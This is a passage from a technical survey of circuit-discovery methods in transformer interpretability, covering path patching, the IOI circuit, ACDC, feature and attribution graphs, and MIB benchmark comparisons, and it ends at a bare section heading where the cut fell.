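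- **Results for individual prompts.** Necessity and sufficiency scores should come with the number of prompts that failed, as well as an average.
- **Enough matched controls.** It takes at least 19 random sets to reach a p-value of 0.05. They should match the circuit in size, layers and strength.
- **Tests of discarded components.** Those with large direct effects need ablating in groups before the paper dismisses them.
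- **Repeated searches.** The paper should run the whole procedure several times and report which components keep appearing.
- **Reworded prompts.** Seth and colleagues divide the circuit's score on paraphrased prompts by its score on the originals. The ratio should stay close to 1.

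## The complete analysis: path patching and whole-model graphs

A complete analysis determines whether each path in a chosen graph matters on a chosen set of prompts, while a ranked search leaves most paths unexamined. Path patching is the usual way to test whether a path matters. Later methods automate the search over all edges between heads and MLP blocks, or build the graph from learned features.

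### Patching one connection

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one attention head, the sender, directly affects a chosen set of receivers. A receiver can be another head's query, key or value input, or the final residual stream. Ordinary activation patching would mix this direct effect with everything the sender causes through other heads. Path patching separates them with four forward passes:

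1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store its activations.
2. Do the same for the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output set to its counterfactual value and all other heads fixed at their original values. Record the inputs that the receivers would get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receivers the recorded inputs, and let everything after them recalculate. The change in the logit difference is the score.

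The other heads' outputs can't change in step 3, so the change reaches the receivers only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. A route through an MLP block therefore counts as direct.

All senders can share the first two passes, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers takes at most 290 passes for each pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs.

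### Finding the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using their sentences with three unrelated names as counterfactuals. They first patched each head's direct connection to the logits at the last token and found three heads that supported the right name and two that opposed it.

The three supporting heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual vector at a name by each head's OV matrix and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

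They then looked for what makes the name movers attend to the right name. That name comes early in the sentence, so its keys probably contain little information about the task. They therefore patched connections into the name movers' queries, and repeated the process for each new group.

| Group | Heads | What they do | Connection that revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the right name to the output | To the logits |
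| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | To the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the name's second mention to its first | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second mention to the token after the first | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
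| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy the name's first mention into the next position | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing | To the logits, after removing the name movers |

These seven groups contain 26 heads. Path patching found the connections, but the descriptions of what the heads do came from other evidence, such as attention patterns and tests on random tokens.

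The S-inhibition heads carry an identity signal (which name is repeated) and a position signal (where that name first appeared). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Reversing the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the repeated name. Reversing only the identity signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. Position therefore matters more than identity, which a list of heads and connections would not have shown.

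With all other heads set to their averages, the 26-head circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. A version with only 13 heads came within 0.1. But in the completeness test, the smaller version fell far behind the full model when random subsets of heads were removed. The 26-head circuit passed with random subsets but failed with subsets chosen to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, so the circuit still leaves out something the model can use.

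They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model depends on finding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary something. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

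### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths from input to output. They illustrate the method with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input can reach the output directly, through either layer alone, or through both. These four paths share parts of the network, so changing the input to one of them would normally change the others. To prevent this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every component whose output goes to more than one place, along with everything that feeds it. They continue until each path has its own copy of the input:

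$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. To test a hypothesis, the researcher gives the original prompt $x$ to the paths that supposedly matter and the counterfactual $x'$ to all the others. For example, the hypothesis that only the path through both layers is unimportant gives

$$G_H(x, x') = f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

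If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Wang and colleagues instead patched a connection that might matter and checked whether this damaged the output.

The average unexplained effect (AUE) is the average difference between the original output and the output under the hypothesis. The difference can be an absolute difference between two numbers or a KL divergence between two sets of probabilities. The average total effect (ATE) is the difference when every path receives the counterfactual. Together they give

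$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}$$

A hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition, and one that no path matters scores 0%. A hypothesis can score below zero if its patched output is further from the original than the counterfactual output is.

As a made-up example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, with an original input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. The normal output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, and the counterfactual output is 0.

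| Paths that get the counterfactual | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input directly to output | 9 + 2 + 0 = 11 | 1 | 92% |
| Through $f_0$ only | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Through $f_1$ only | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Through both layers | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Both paths that enter $f_1$ | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | 25% |

The two paths into $f_1$ have unexplained effects of 5 and 8 when tested separately, but only 9 when tested together, because squaring makes them interact. Testing each path alone therefore can't replace testing the whole hypothesis at once.

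Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual prompt for all the unimportant paths. If three identical components feed into an average, using one prompt for all three gives a value the model could normally produce, while using a different prompt for each may give a blend that never occurs in practice. Using one prompt also lets the software calculate repeated parts only once.

Like faithfulness, the proportion explained measures how well the chosen parts work without the rest. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing two averages, so an output that is too high on one prompt can cancel one that is too low on another. The proportion explained avoids this by using the size of the difference from the full model's output on each example.

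### Refining the account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their method to test the textbook explanation of induction. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks, and they ran it on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web documents. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the previous token, and two heads in the second layer showed induction patterns.

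They measured the absolute change in the model's loss at each token. For the 0% baseline, they fed text from another document to every path through the two induction heads. The percentages below therefore show how much of the two heads' effect each hypothesis explains across all kinds of text.

| Hypothesis | What it allows the induction heads to use | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | The current token for queries, the token to be copied for values, and the previous-token head for keys | 28.2% |
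| Same-token routes added | What all eight first-layer heads compute from those tokens, and from the preceding token for keys | 48.6% |
| Longer matches added | Up to three tokens of context for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| General repetition added | For one head's keys, also the token to be copied | 73.5% |

The same-token routes made sense because several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. Their outputs contain a transformed copy of that token, which an induction head could use along with the direct copy. Tested separately, these routes raised the score from 64.1% to 86.2% for values and from 48.7% to 72.6% for queries, but only from 53.5% to 55.8% for keys. The small gain for keys suggested that keys depend on information from earlier tokens.

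The researchers therefore let the heads match longer sequences. If a text contains "A1 A2 B" and later "A1 A2", the model can assign B a higher probability than if only A2 matched. Another first-layer head attended to several recent tokens, so it could supply this information. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well.

For the last addition, they examined individual tokens where the hypothesis still failed. In one article, "Newport Folk" appeared before "Newport Jazz". The original model used induction to predict "Folk" after the second "Newport", so the patched model did better on "Jazz". But the patched model did worse on repeated names such as "Newport" itself. One induction head also seemed to raise the probability of any earlier token that tends to be repeated, whatever came before it. This requires the head's keys to depend on the token it might copy.

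Results on two kinds of text supported this explanation. Before the last addition, the unexplained effect was 0.219 out of 0.907 (76% explained) where induction helps, and 0.777 out of 1.444 (46% explained) where an uncommon token is repeated. For all text, the same table gives 0.244 out of 0.432 (44% explained), which doesn't match the 55.2% reported elsewhere in the paper, so the subset figures may come from a slightly different set-up.

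A rising score is weak evidence for the added paths, because a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100%. The evidence is stronger because some additions helped far more than others and the researchers had a specific reason for each one. The textbook account could still describe induction correctly despite its low score, because the two heads also do other things. The score shows that a correct description of a head's best-known role can leave most of its effect unexplained.

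### Adding heads in ranked order

Building hypotheses by hand is slow, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried the quick automatic method described earlier. They ranked the heads by taking one at a time, giving every path through it a prompt with a different number, and measuring the KL divergence from the normal output. On number ranges, two heads accounted for 72.8% of the effect and eight for 98.0%.

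The top two heads were head 1 of layer 9 and head 8 of layer 8, counting from zero. The method combines a local ranking with a complete test, because each hypothesis treats all the other heads as unimportant. The researchers expected more advanced searches to do better, since a greedy search doesn't look for heads that matter only in combination.

Which heads looked important depended on the counterfactual. Two more heads stood out when the number was corrupted with noise instead of replaced with another number. The probability that the model would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% when the input to one of these heads was corrupted with noise, but only to 88.0% when another number was patched in. The other head gave similar results. These heads may help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, without affecting which number comes next.

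### Why a high score isn't proof

A complete analysis can still assign paths the wrong roles. Proving the assignment correct would require testing every possible input. Path patching normally tests only a sample, which can miss rare prompts where the hypothesis fails badly. The results also may not hold for other kinds of prompts, since the effects of two paths may cancel out on the tested prompts but not elsewhere.

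The score depends on its denominator too. If the model is very confident, the counterfactual can produce a very large loss, which makes even a poor hypothesis look good. Suppose the loss is 0.1 normally, 10 with the counterfactual, and 1.1 under the hypothesis. The proportion explained is 1 − 1/9.9, or about 90%. But the probability of the right token has fallen from about 90% to 33%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that a better comparison is the loss of a uniform guess, or of a guess based on how common each answer is.

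The score also measures only sufficiency, so it can miss redundant paths.

### Testing every edge with ACDC

Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, automates the search through edges. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes it, the researcher still chooses the behaviour, prompts, measure and graph. Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the current circuit, which at first contains every edge. ACDC then works as follows:

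1. Visit the components in order from the output to the input.
2. For each edge that enters a component, temporarily replace what it carries with its counterfactual value.
3. Remove the edge permanently if this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a threshold $\tau$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \text{ without the edge}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Removed edges keep their counterfactual values, so ACDC tests each new edge in an increasingly altered model. The order in which it tests edges can therefore affect the result, as it did in one of the paper's experiments. The threshold also limits only how much each removal can raise the divergence, not the total increase. With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC would accept ten removals that each raise the divergence by 0.09, for a total increase of 0.9.

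The resulting circuit is less precise than a list of paths. If it includes edges from A and D into B, and from B to C and E, it includes all four paths through B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method could keep A→B→C and D→B→E while excluding A→B→E, because each path has its own copy of B.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. On IOI, it returned a circuit with nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. It missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit unless the threshold was much lower, which also brought in many heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. With logit difference as the metric instead of KL divergence, it didn't find them at any threshold.

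The choice of threshold matters even when ACDC agrees with human researchers. The paper also tested a four-layer model that completes Python documentation and has to choose the right variable name. A positive logit difference means the right name scores higher than the wrong ones.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, low KL threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
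| ACDC, higher KL threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, using the logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Edges proposed by earlier researchers | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one that earlier researchers proposed but lacked the software to test. On average, however, both circuits favour the wrong name, so neither is sufficient for the task, though they may contain the most recognisable part of the mechanism.

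The nine-head IOI run took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100, using 50 sentences and one input per head. Larger runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. O'Neill and Bui note that ACDC can separate queries, keys and values, but that its developers mostly used whole heads and MLP blocks to keep running times reasonable.

Another approach, edge pruning, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge pruning can recover connections more faithfully, but requires changes to the model's architecture and more memory.

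### Sparse feature circuits

Even if ACDC correctly finds an edge between two heads, it doesn't show what information the edge carries. Marks and colleagues addressed this by building a graph whose nodes are autoencoder features and reconstruction errors, each at a particular token. The graph covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Because it includes the error terms, it reproduces the original model's activations exactly.

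Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of every node with integrated gradients and discard those below a threshold. They then score the edges and discard those below a second threshold. This produces a graph of the whole model, but because they use gradients to choose which parts to keep, it is less reliable than a graph built by testing each part.

Scoring an edge between two residual-stream features needs a correction, because the earlier feature can also affect the later one through an attention or MLP feature between them. Let $u$ be the earlier activation, $d$ the later one, and $m$ any activation in between. The estimated effect of the direct edge is

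$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_m \frac{\partial d}{\partial m}\frac{\partial m}{\partial u}\right)(u' - u)$$

where $M$ is the measure and $u'$ is the counterfactual activation. Suppose raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 5 in total. If it also raises an MLP feature by 2, and each unit of that feature raises $d$ by 1.5, then 3 of the 5 came through the MLP feature. The direct edge gets credit for only 2.

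On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. When the circuits were built from neurons instead of features, reaching half the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. These tests left out the first third of each circuit, because early features often respond to specific words that don't appear in the test sentences. Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits.

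The graphs that people interpreted were smaller and explained much less. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the performance depends on nodes outside them. The circuits showed two readable routes. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other first carries this information to the end of the clause between the subject and its verb.

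In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could use such a graph to change a model. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. A person examined the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The person's judgments about the features were therefore accurate enough to be useful, even though the graph was not a full explanation.

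Training the autoencoders takes the most compute, and each one for Pythia-70M needed about 2 billion tokens. Researchers can reuse them for any behaviour, and trained autoencoders are already available for some models, including Gemma 2 2B.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graphs contain the active features, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. Each edge weight is the sum of a source's effects on a target through the residual stream and any attention heads, much as in Dunefsky and colleagues' work.

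With attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the edges entering a feature add up to its input before the non-linear step. The graph therefore accounts for every active feature's input on that prompt. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so any route traced back to one stops there.

To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence over all paths to the output. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale the edges entering each node to add up to one. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, then $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-edge paths, $A^3$ that of all three-edge paths, and so on. The sum is

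$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This gives the total influence of every node on every other node without listing the paths.

For example, suppose a logit gets 75% of its input from a feature and 25% directly from a token. The feature gets 80% of its input from the same token and 20% from an error node. The token's influence on the logit is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Using absolute values keeps paths that would otherwise cancel, but it also ranks a node highly when its positive and negative effects cancel in the model.

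Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence. The table shows four versions of a graph for one prompt where the model completes an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
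| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read and lowers the score by only 0.17. On longer prompts, a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people usually group similar features by hand before interpreting them.

The replacement score is a stricter measure that counts only the influence reaching the output from input tokens, not from error nodes. In one example, a graph made with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders trained separately for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Small errors at each step add up along a path, which makes a complete path much harder to explain than the inputs to individual nodes.

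Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. The largest had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Once trained, they can produce graphs for any number of prompts. They also shorten the paths, because one feature can replace a series of similar features in successive layers. On one analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. But the original model may use that series of steps, in which case the shorter path misrepresents its mechanism.

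The graph describes the substitute model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores. When they made the same changes in both models, the resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An edge between nearby layers is therefore easier to trust than a long chain of edges.

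## How local rankings compare with complete analyses

A local ranking can identify the same important components and edges as a complete analysis, or produce a circuit that performs as well, but methods that do one don't always do the other.

### Overlap with the known IOI circuit

Researchers usually describe overlap with a reference circuit by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a method's findings that appear in the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the reference circuit that the method found. For IOI, the usual reference is the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand.

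Automatic searches that test every edge don't fully reproduce the hand-built circuits. On IOI, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-built circuit, so its precision is 100% but its recall is 35%. On greater-than, it found 68 edges, all among the 262 in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, for a recall of 26%. A local method with moderate recall may therefore match the hand-built circuit at least as closely as a complete search does.

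IPE, the path search by Brunello and colleagues, found 97.5% of the reference circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. The reference left out the two heads that lower the correct name's logit, because the search kept only paths that favour that name. Both percentages measure recall, which is easy to raise by making the circuit larger. A circuit containing the whole model would score 100%, and IPE's circuits grow exponentially as its threshold falls.

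Most of the missing edges probably connect nodes that IPE did find. If a random 2.5% of nodes were missing, only about 5% of edges would lose an endpoint. Brunello and colleagues point out that the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, which makes the right ones harder to find. Some edges may also be missing because the two analyses define edges differently. Wang and colleagues counted a route through an MLP block as a direct connection between two heads, whereas IPE treats the block as a separate step. The same flow could then appear as one edge in the reference and as two edges in IPE's circuit.

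Besides the known heads, Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes picked up several that are active on nearly every sentence. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how generic such results can be by tracing routes through BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, on 50 English and 50 Chinese IOI sentences. The heads' activation frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, but also 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated task, putting verbs into the past tense. Many of the heads common to both English tasks were active on Chinese IOI too, so they may be useful for most text.

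Franco and colleagues report high precision and recall for ACC++ on IOI, greater-than and a task about gendered pronouns. ACC++ overlapped with the reference circuits about as much as the original ACC method did, although ACC++ produces much smaller graphs. According to Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the reference for each task and model was the first circuit reported. A component that the model uses but the first researchers missed would therefore count as an error.

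Exact measurements can also produce a misleading ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), patching alone gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small a score of 0.74 and the regular name movers 0.14. The backups take over when the regular name movers are missing, which hides the regular name movers' importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held randomly chosen later components at their original values during each patch and averaged the results. This reversed the order, with 1.16 for the regular name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

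Path patching largely avoids the problem because it holds all other heads fixed while it measures a direct connection. Its advantage over a simple ranking therefore comes partly from this better measurement, and not just from covering more edges.

### Scores on a common benchmark

Overlap is a useful measure only if the reference circuit can be trusted. The MIB benchmark instead tests how well circuits of different sizes perform, using CPR (higher is better) and CMD (lower is better). The table covers IOI and a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. It combines Brunello and colleagues' results with three other leaderboard entries from Arad and colleagues' report on the 2025 shared task.

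| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | Qwen-2.5, IOI: CPR | Qwen-2.5, IOI: CMD | Qwen-2.5, choice: CPR | Qwen-2.5, choice: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Edge activation patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
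| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Learned selection of edges (UGS) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
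| Filtered edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Combination of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |

On GPT-2, IPE with counterfactuals nearly matches edge activation patching, which measures every edge. Both have a CPR above 2, so on average their circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does. On Qwen-2.5, IPE's CPR falls to 0.35, not far above a random ranking's and well below edge activation patching's 1.21. Information flow routes score low on both models.

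Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE found too few edges in Qwen-2.5. The model has many more layers than GPT-2, so the search spends much of its effort on new paths through edges it has already scored. Finding too few edges would greatly lower IPE's score on this benchmark, because large circuits determine most of the score and a ranking that covers only a few per cent of the edges can't determine which others to add to them. The low score could therefore mean that IPE chose the wrong paths or that its list was too short, and results for each circuit size would show which.

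The benchmark also can't measure how well IPE distinguishes between paths. To enter, Brunello and colleagues had to convert their path scores into edge scores by adding up the scores of all paths through each edge.

Measuring every edge's effect exactly doesn't guarantee the best result. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, edge activation patching, which measures the effects exactly, had a CMD of 0.49, while integrated gradients, which only estimates them, had 0.01 or 0.02. This may be because the benchmark keeps or replaces many edges at once, whereas patching changes them one at a time and so underrates edges that can substitute for each other.

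Arad and colleagues' tables include edge activation patching results only for GPT-2 and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, while gradient methods have results for models up to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark therefore has no exact edge-by-edge ranking to compare with the gradient methods on the larger models.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues achieved the highest CPR scores in the table, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They averaged three kinds of gradient score with the results of edge pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall, since the best method depended on the measure.

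JuntaLearner, a more recent method from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, searches for groups of components directly. It repeatedly patches sets of attention heads and learns which sets have the largest effect. It starts with large sets, to catch effects that appear only when several heads change together, then shrinks them to isolate the heads that matter. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that its circuits beat those published for Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, on CMD and on two measures of what happens when the circuit is removed. They used the benchmark's public test set, but the table's scores come from the private one, so the results shouldn't be ranked together.

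### Is the benchmark fair to methods without a contrast?

MIB's tests replace everything outside the circuit with its value on a counterfactual prompt, so a method scores better if it finds what differs between the two prompts. Information flow routes and the version of IPE that removes paths instead look for whatever contributed to the answer on the original prompt.

For example, suppose one edge contributes 5 to the logit difference on both prompts, and another contributes 2 on the original and −1 on the counterfactual. A method that doesn't contrast the two prompts ranks the first edge higher. But replacing the first edge's value with its counterfactual value changes nothing, while doing the same to the second lowers the logit difference by 3. On the benchmark, including the first edge therefore makes the circuit larger without improving it. If the benchmark set edges to zero instead,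 the first edge would matter more.

IPE's results on GPT-2 suggest that this effect can be large. Replacing paths with counterfactuals instead of removing them raised the CPR from 0.72 to 2.24, but made IPE only slightly better at finding the known IOI heads. The two versions found somewhat different heads, and together they covered all the nodes in the reference circuit. Counterfactuals didn't help on Qwen-2.5, so the missing contrast can't be the main reason for IPE's low scores there.

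Attribution patching allows a cleaner comparison, because Arad and colleagues report results for two versions, one using the counterfactual activation as the replacement value and the other using an average. The counterfactual version had the better CMD in all 11 combinations of model and task, with gaps ranging from 0.26 on IOI in GPT-2 to 0.02 on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1.

The order reverses on InterpBench, which uses small models trained to contain a known circuit. The version with averages scored 0.78 there, and the counterfactual version scored 0.73. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores 0.44. The difference is small, but it suggests that a method can do worse on the counterfactual test without being worse at finding the right edges.

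The benchmark is fair if the question is why the model gives this answer instead of the counterfactual's answer. A low score is much weaker evidence about a method designed to find everything the model used. To judge such a method, we would need to repeat the test with zeros or averages as the replacement values.

Even then, a method could score well by including heads that the model needs for almost any text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues address this with a measure called "net". They remove a circuit, measure the damage to the target task (capped at 1), and subtract the average damage to other tasks. If removing an IOI circuit destroys the model's IOI performance but also reduces its performance on other tasks by an average of 30%, the net score is 0.7. This would be a useful test for information flow routes, whose main weakness is that they include these generic heads.

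Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight than CPR and CMD do. This weighting suits local tracing better, since few people would try to read a circuit containing half the model.

### Greater-than at two levels of detail

Several methods have traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and they broadly agree about the important components.

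| Analysis | Units | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching by hand | Heads and MLP blocks | Heads carry the start year to the end, and late MLP blocks compare it with possible answers |
| ACDC | Heads and MLP blocks | 68 edges, all in the hand-built circuit |
| Information flow routes | Attention heads | The known heads rank highly, along with many others |
| Transcoder trace | Features | Features in the MLP block of layer 10 receive the year through head 1 of layer 9 |

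Hanna and colleagues had already shown by patching that the MLP block of layer 10, counting from zero, was important, and they had examined its individual neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues found the same block by running their path search on a single prompt about a war that began in 1737. The strongest paths went through features of that block, and those features got their input through head 1 of layer 9.

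They then used all 100 two-digit endings for the start year and selected the features in the block whose activations varied most. They traced these features back through the same head to first-layer features for two-digit numbers. The strongest connections in the weights, regardless of the prompt, also included such features. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence and is good evidence that the route carries the start year.

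The features also suggest how the block might make the comparison. The features that varied most each respond to a certain range of start years and raise the logits of later years. With several such features covering different ranges, the block could favour the right answers without calculating the difference between two numbers. Patching a whole MLP block shows that the block matters but can't show what each feature does.

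Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether features describe the block more compactly than neurons. They ranked 100 of each by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept the top few, set the rest to zero, and measured the model's performance as they kept more. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level.

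Performance then dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, number 5315, which raised the logits of all two-digit years by similar amounts instead of favouring the later ones. Removing this feature improved the transcoder's performance, but the transcoder still didn't match the original model.

Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this even boost may explain the harm, but it can't be the whole explanation. Raising every year's logit by the same amount wouldn't change the years' probabilities relative to each other. It would only make years more likely relative to other tokens, which should help on this task. The harm more likely comes from the small differences between years or from a side effect, such as a change in the scale of layer normalisation. The feature may also be an error in the transcoder that has no counterpart in GPT-2.

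The comparison has two other limits. It ranks units by variation rather than by their scores in the path search, so it tests how compactly features describe the block, not how well the search ranks them. It also compares features with neurons in a single MLP block while the rest of the model runs normally, so the results don't show that a whole greater-than circuit would need fewer features than neurons.

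Patching and the transcoder trace complement each other on this task. Patching shows that GPT-2 itself depends on the block, and the trace gives a readable account of what the block does. The trace alone would not show whether the original model works that way.

### Time and human effort

The information flow routes method was about 100 times faster than ACDC on IOI, taking 5 seconds instead of 8 minutes. This comparison is from 2024, and Ferrando and Voita took ACDC's time from the ACDC paper, so the hardware may have differed. ACDC also checks the output after each change, while the information flow routes method only estimates which parts contributed.

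ACDC is no longer the obvious alternative. Attribution patching scores every edge in three passes through the model, so most of the speed advantage over ACDC comes from avoiding separate interventions rather than from skipping edges.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses regression to find circuits without interventions. Its method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each prompt and saves the activations. It then predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, using as few connections as possible. On 16 InterpBench models and an IOI task, CircuitLasso recovered the known edges about as accurately as attribution patching with integrated gradients, and took a fraction of the time.

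The compute CircuitLasso needs grows with the square of the number of places in the model that it covers, so it isn't always the more efficient method. Yin and colleagues could guarantee an advantage only when the prompts are long enough relative to that number. The method also describes how activations vary together across many prompts, so it returns one circuit per task and can't explain a single answer.

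Path searches can be slower than complete edge rankings. Scoring every edge with IPE would require a threshold so low that the search would take too much computation to be practical, and Brunello and colleagues consider their current version unsuitable for much larger models. Transcoder traces are fast, but someone has to train the transcoders first.

Human effort is harder to compare. Path patching needs matched pairs of prompts, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a case where no suitable pair exists. "Walk" and "walked" make a natural pair for studying the English past tense, but Chinese verbs don't change with tense. Information flow routes worked in both languages. In the multilingual model Qwen2-0.5B, they revealed a head that was often active in English but not in Chinese, and a copying head active in both.

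Neither path patching nor information flow routes can show what the important heads do, so someone still has to work that out. The automatic descriptions in ACC++ help, but less in larger models. The time saved finding a circuit may therefore be small compared with the time spent understanding it.

### Ranking first, then path patching

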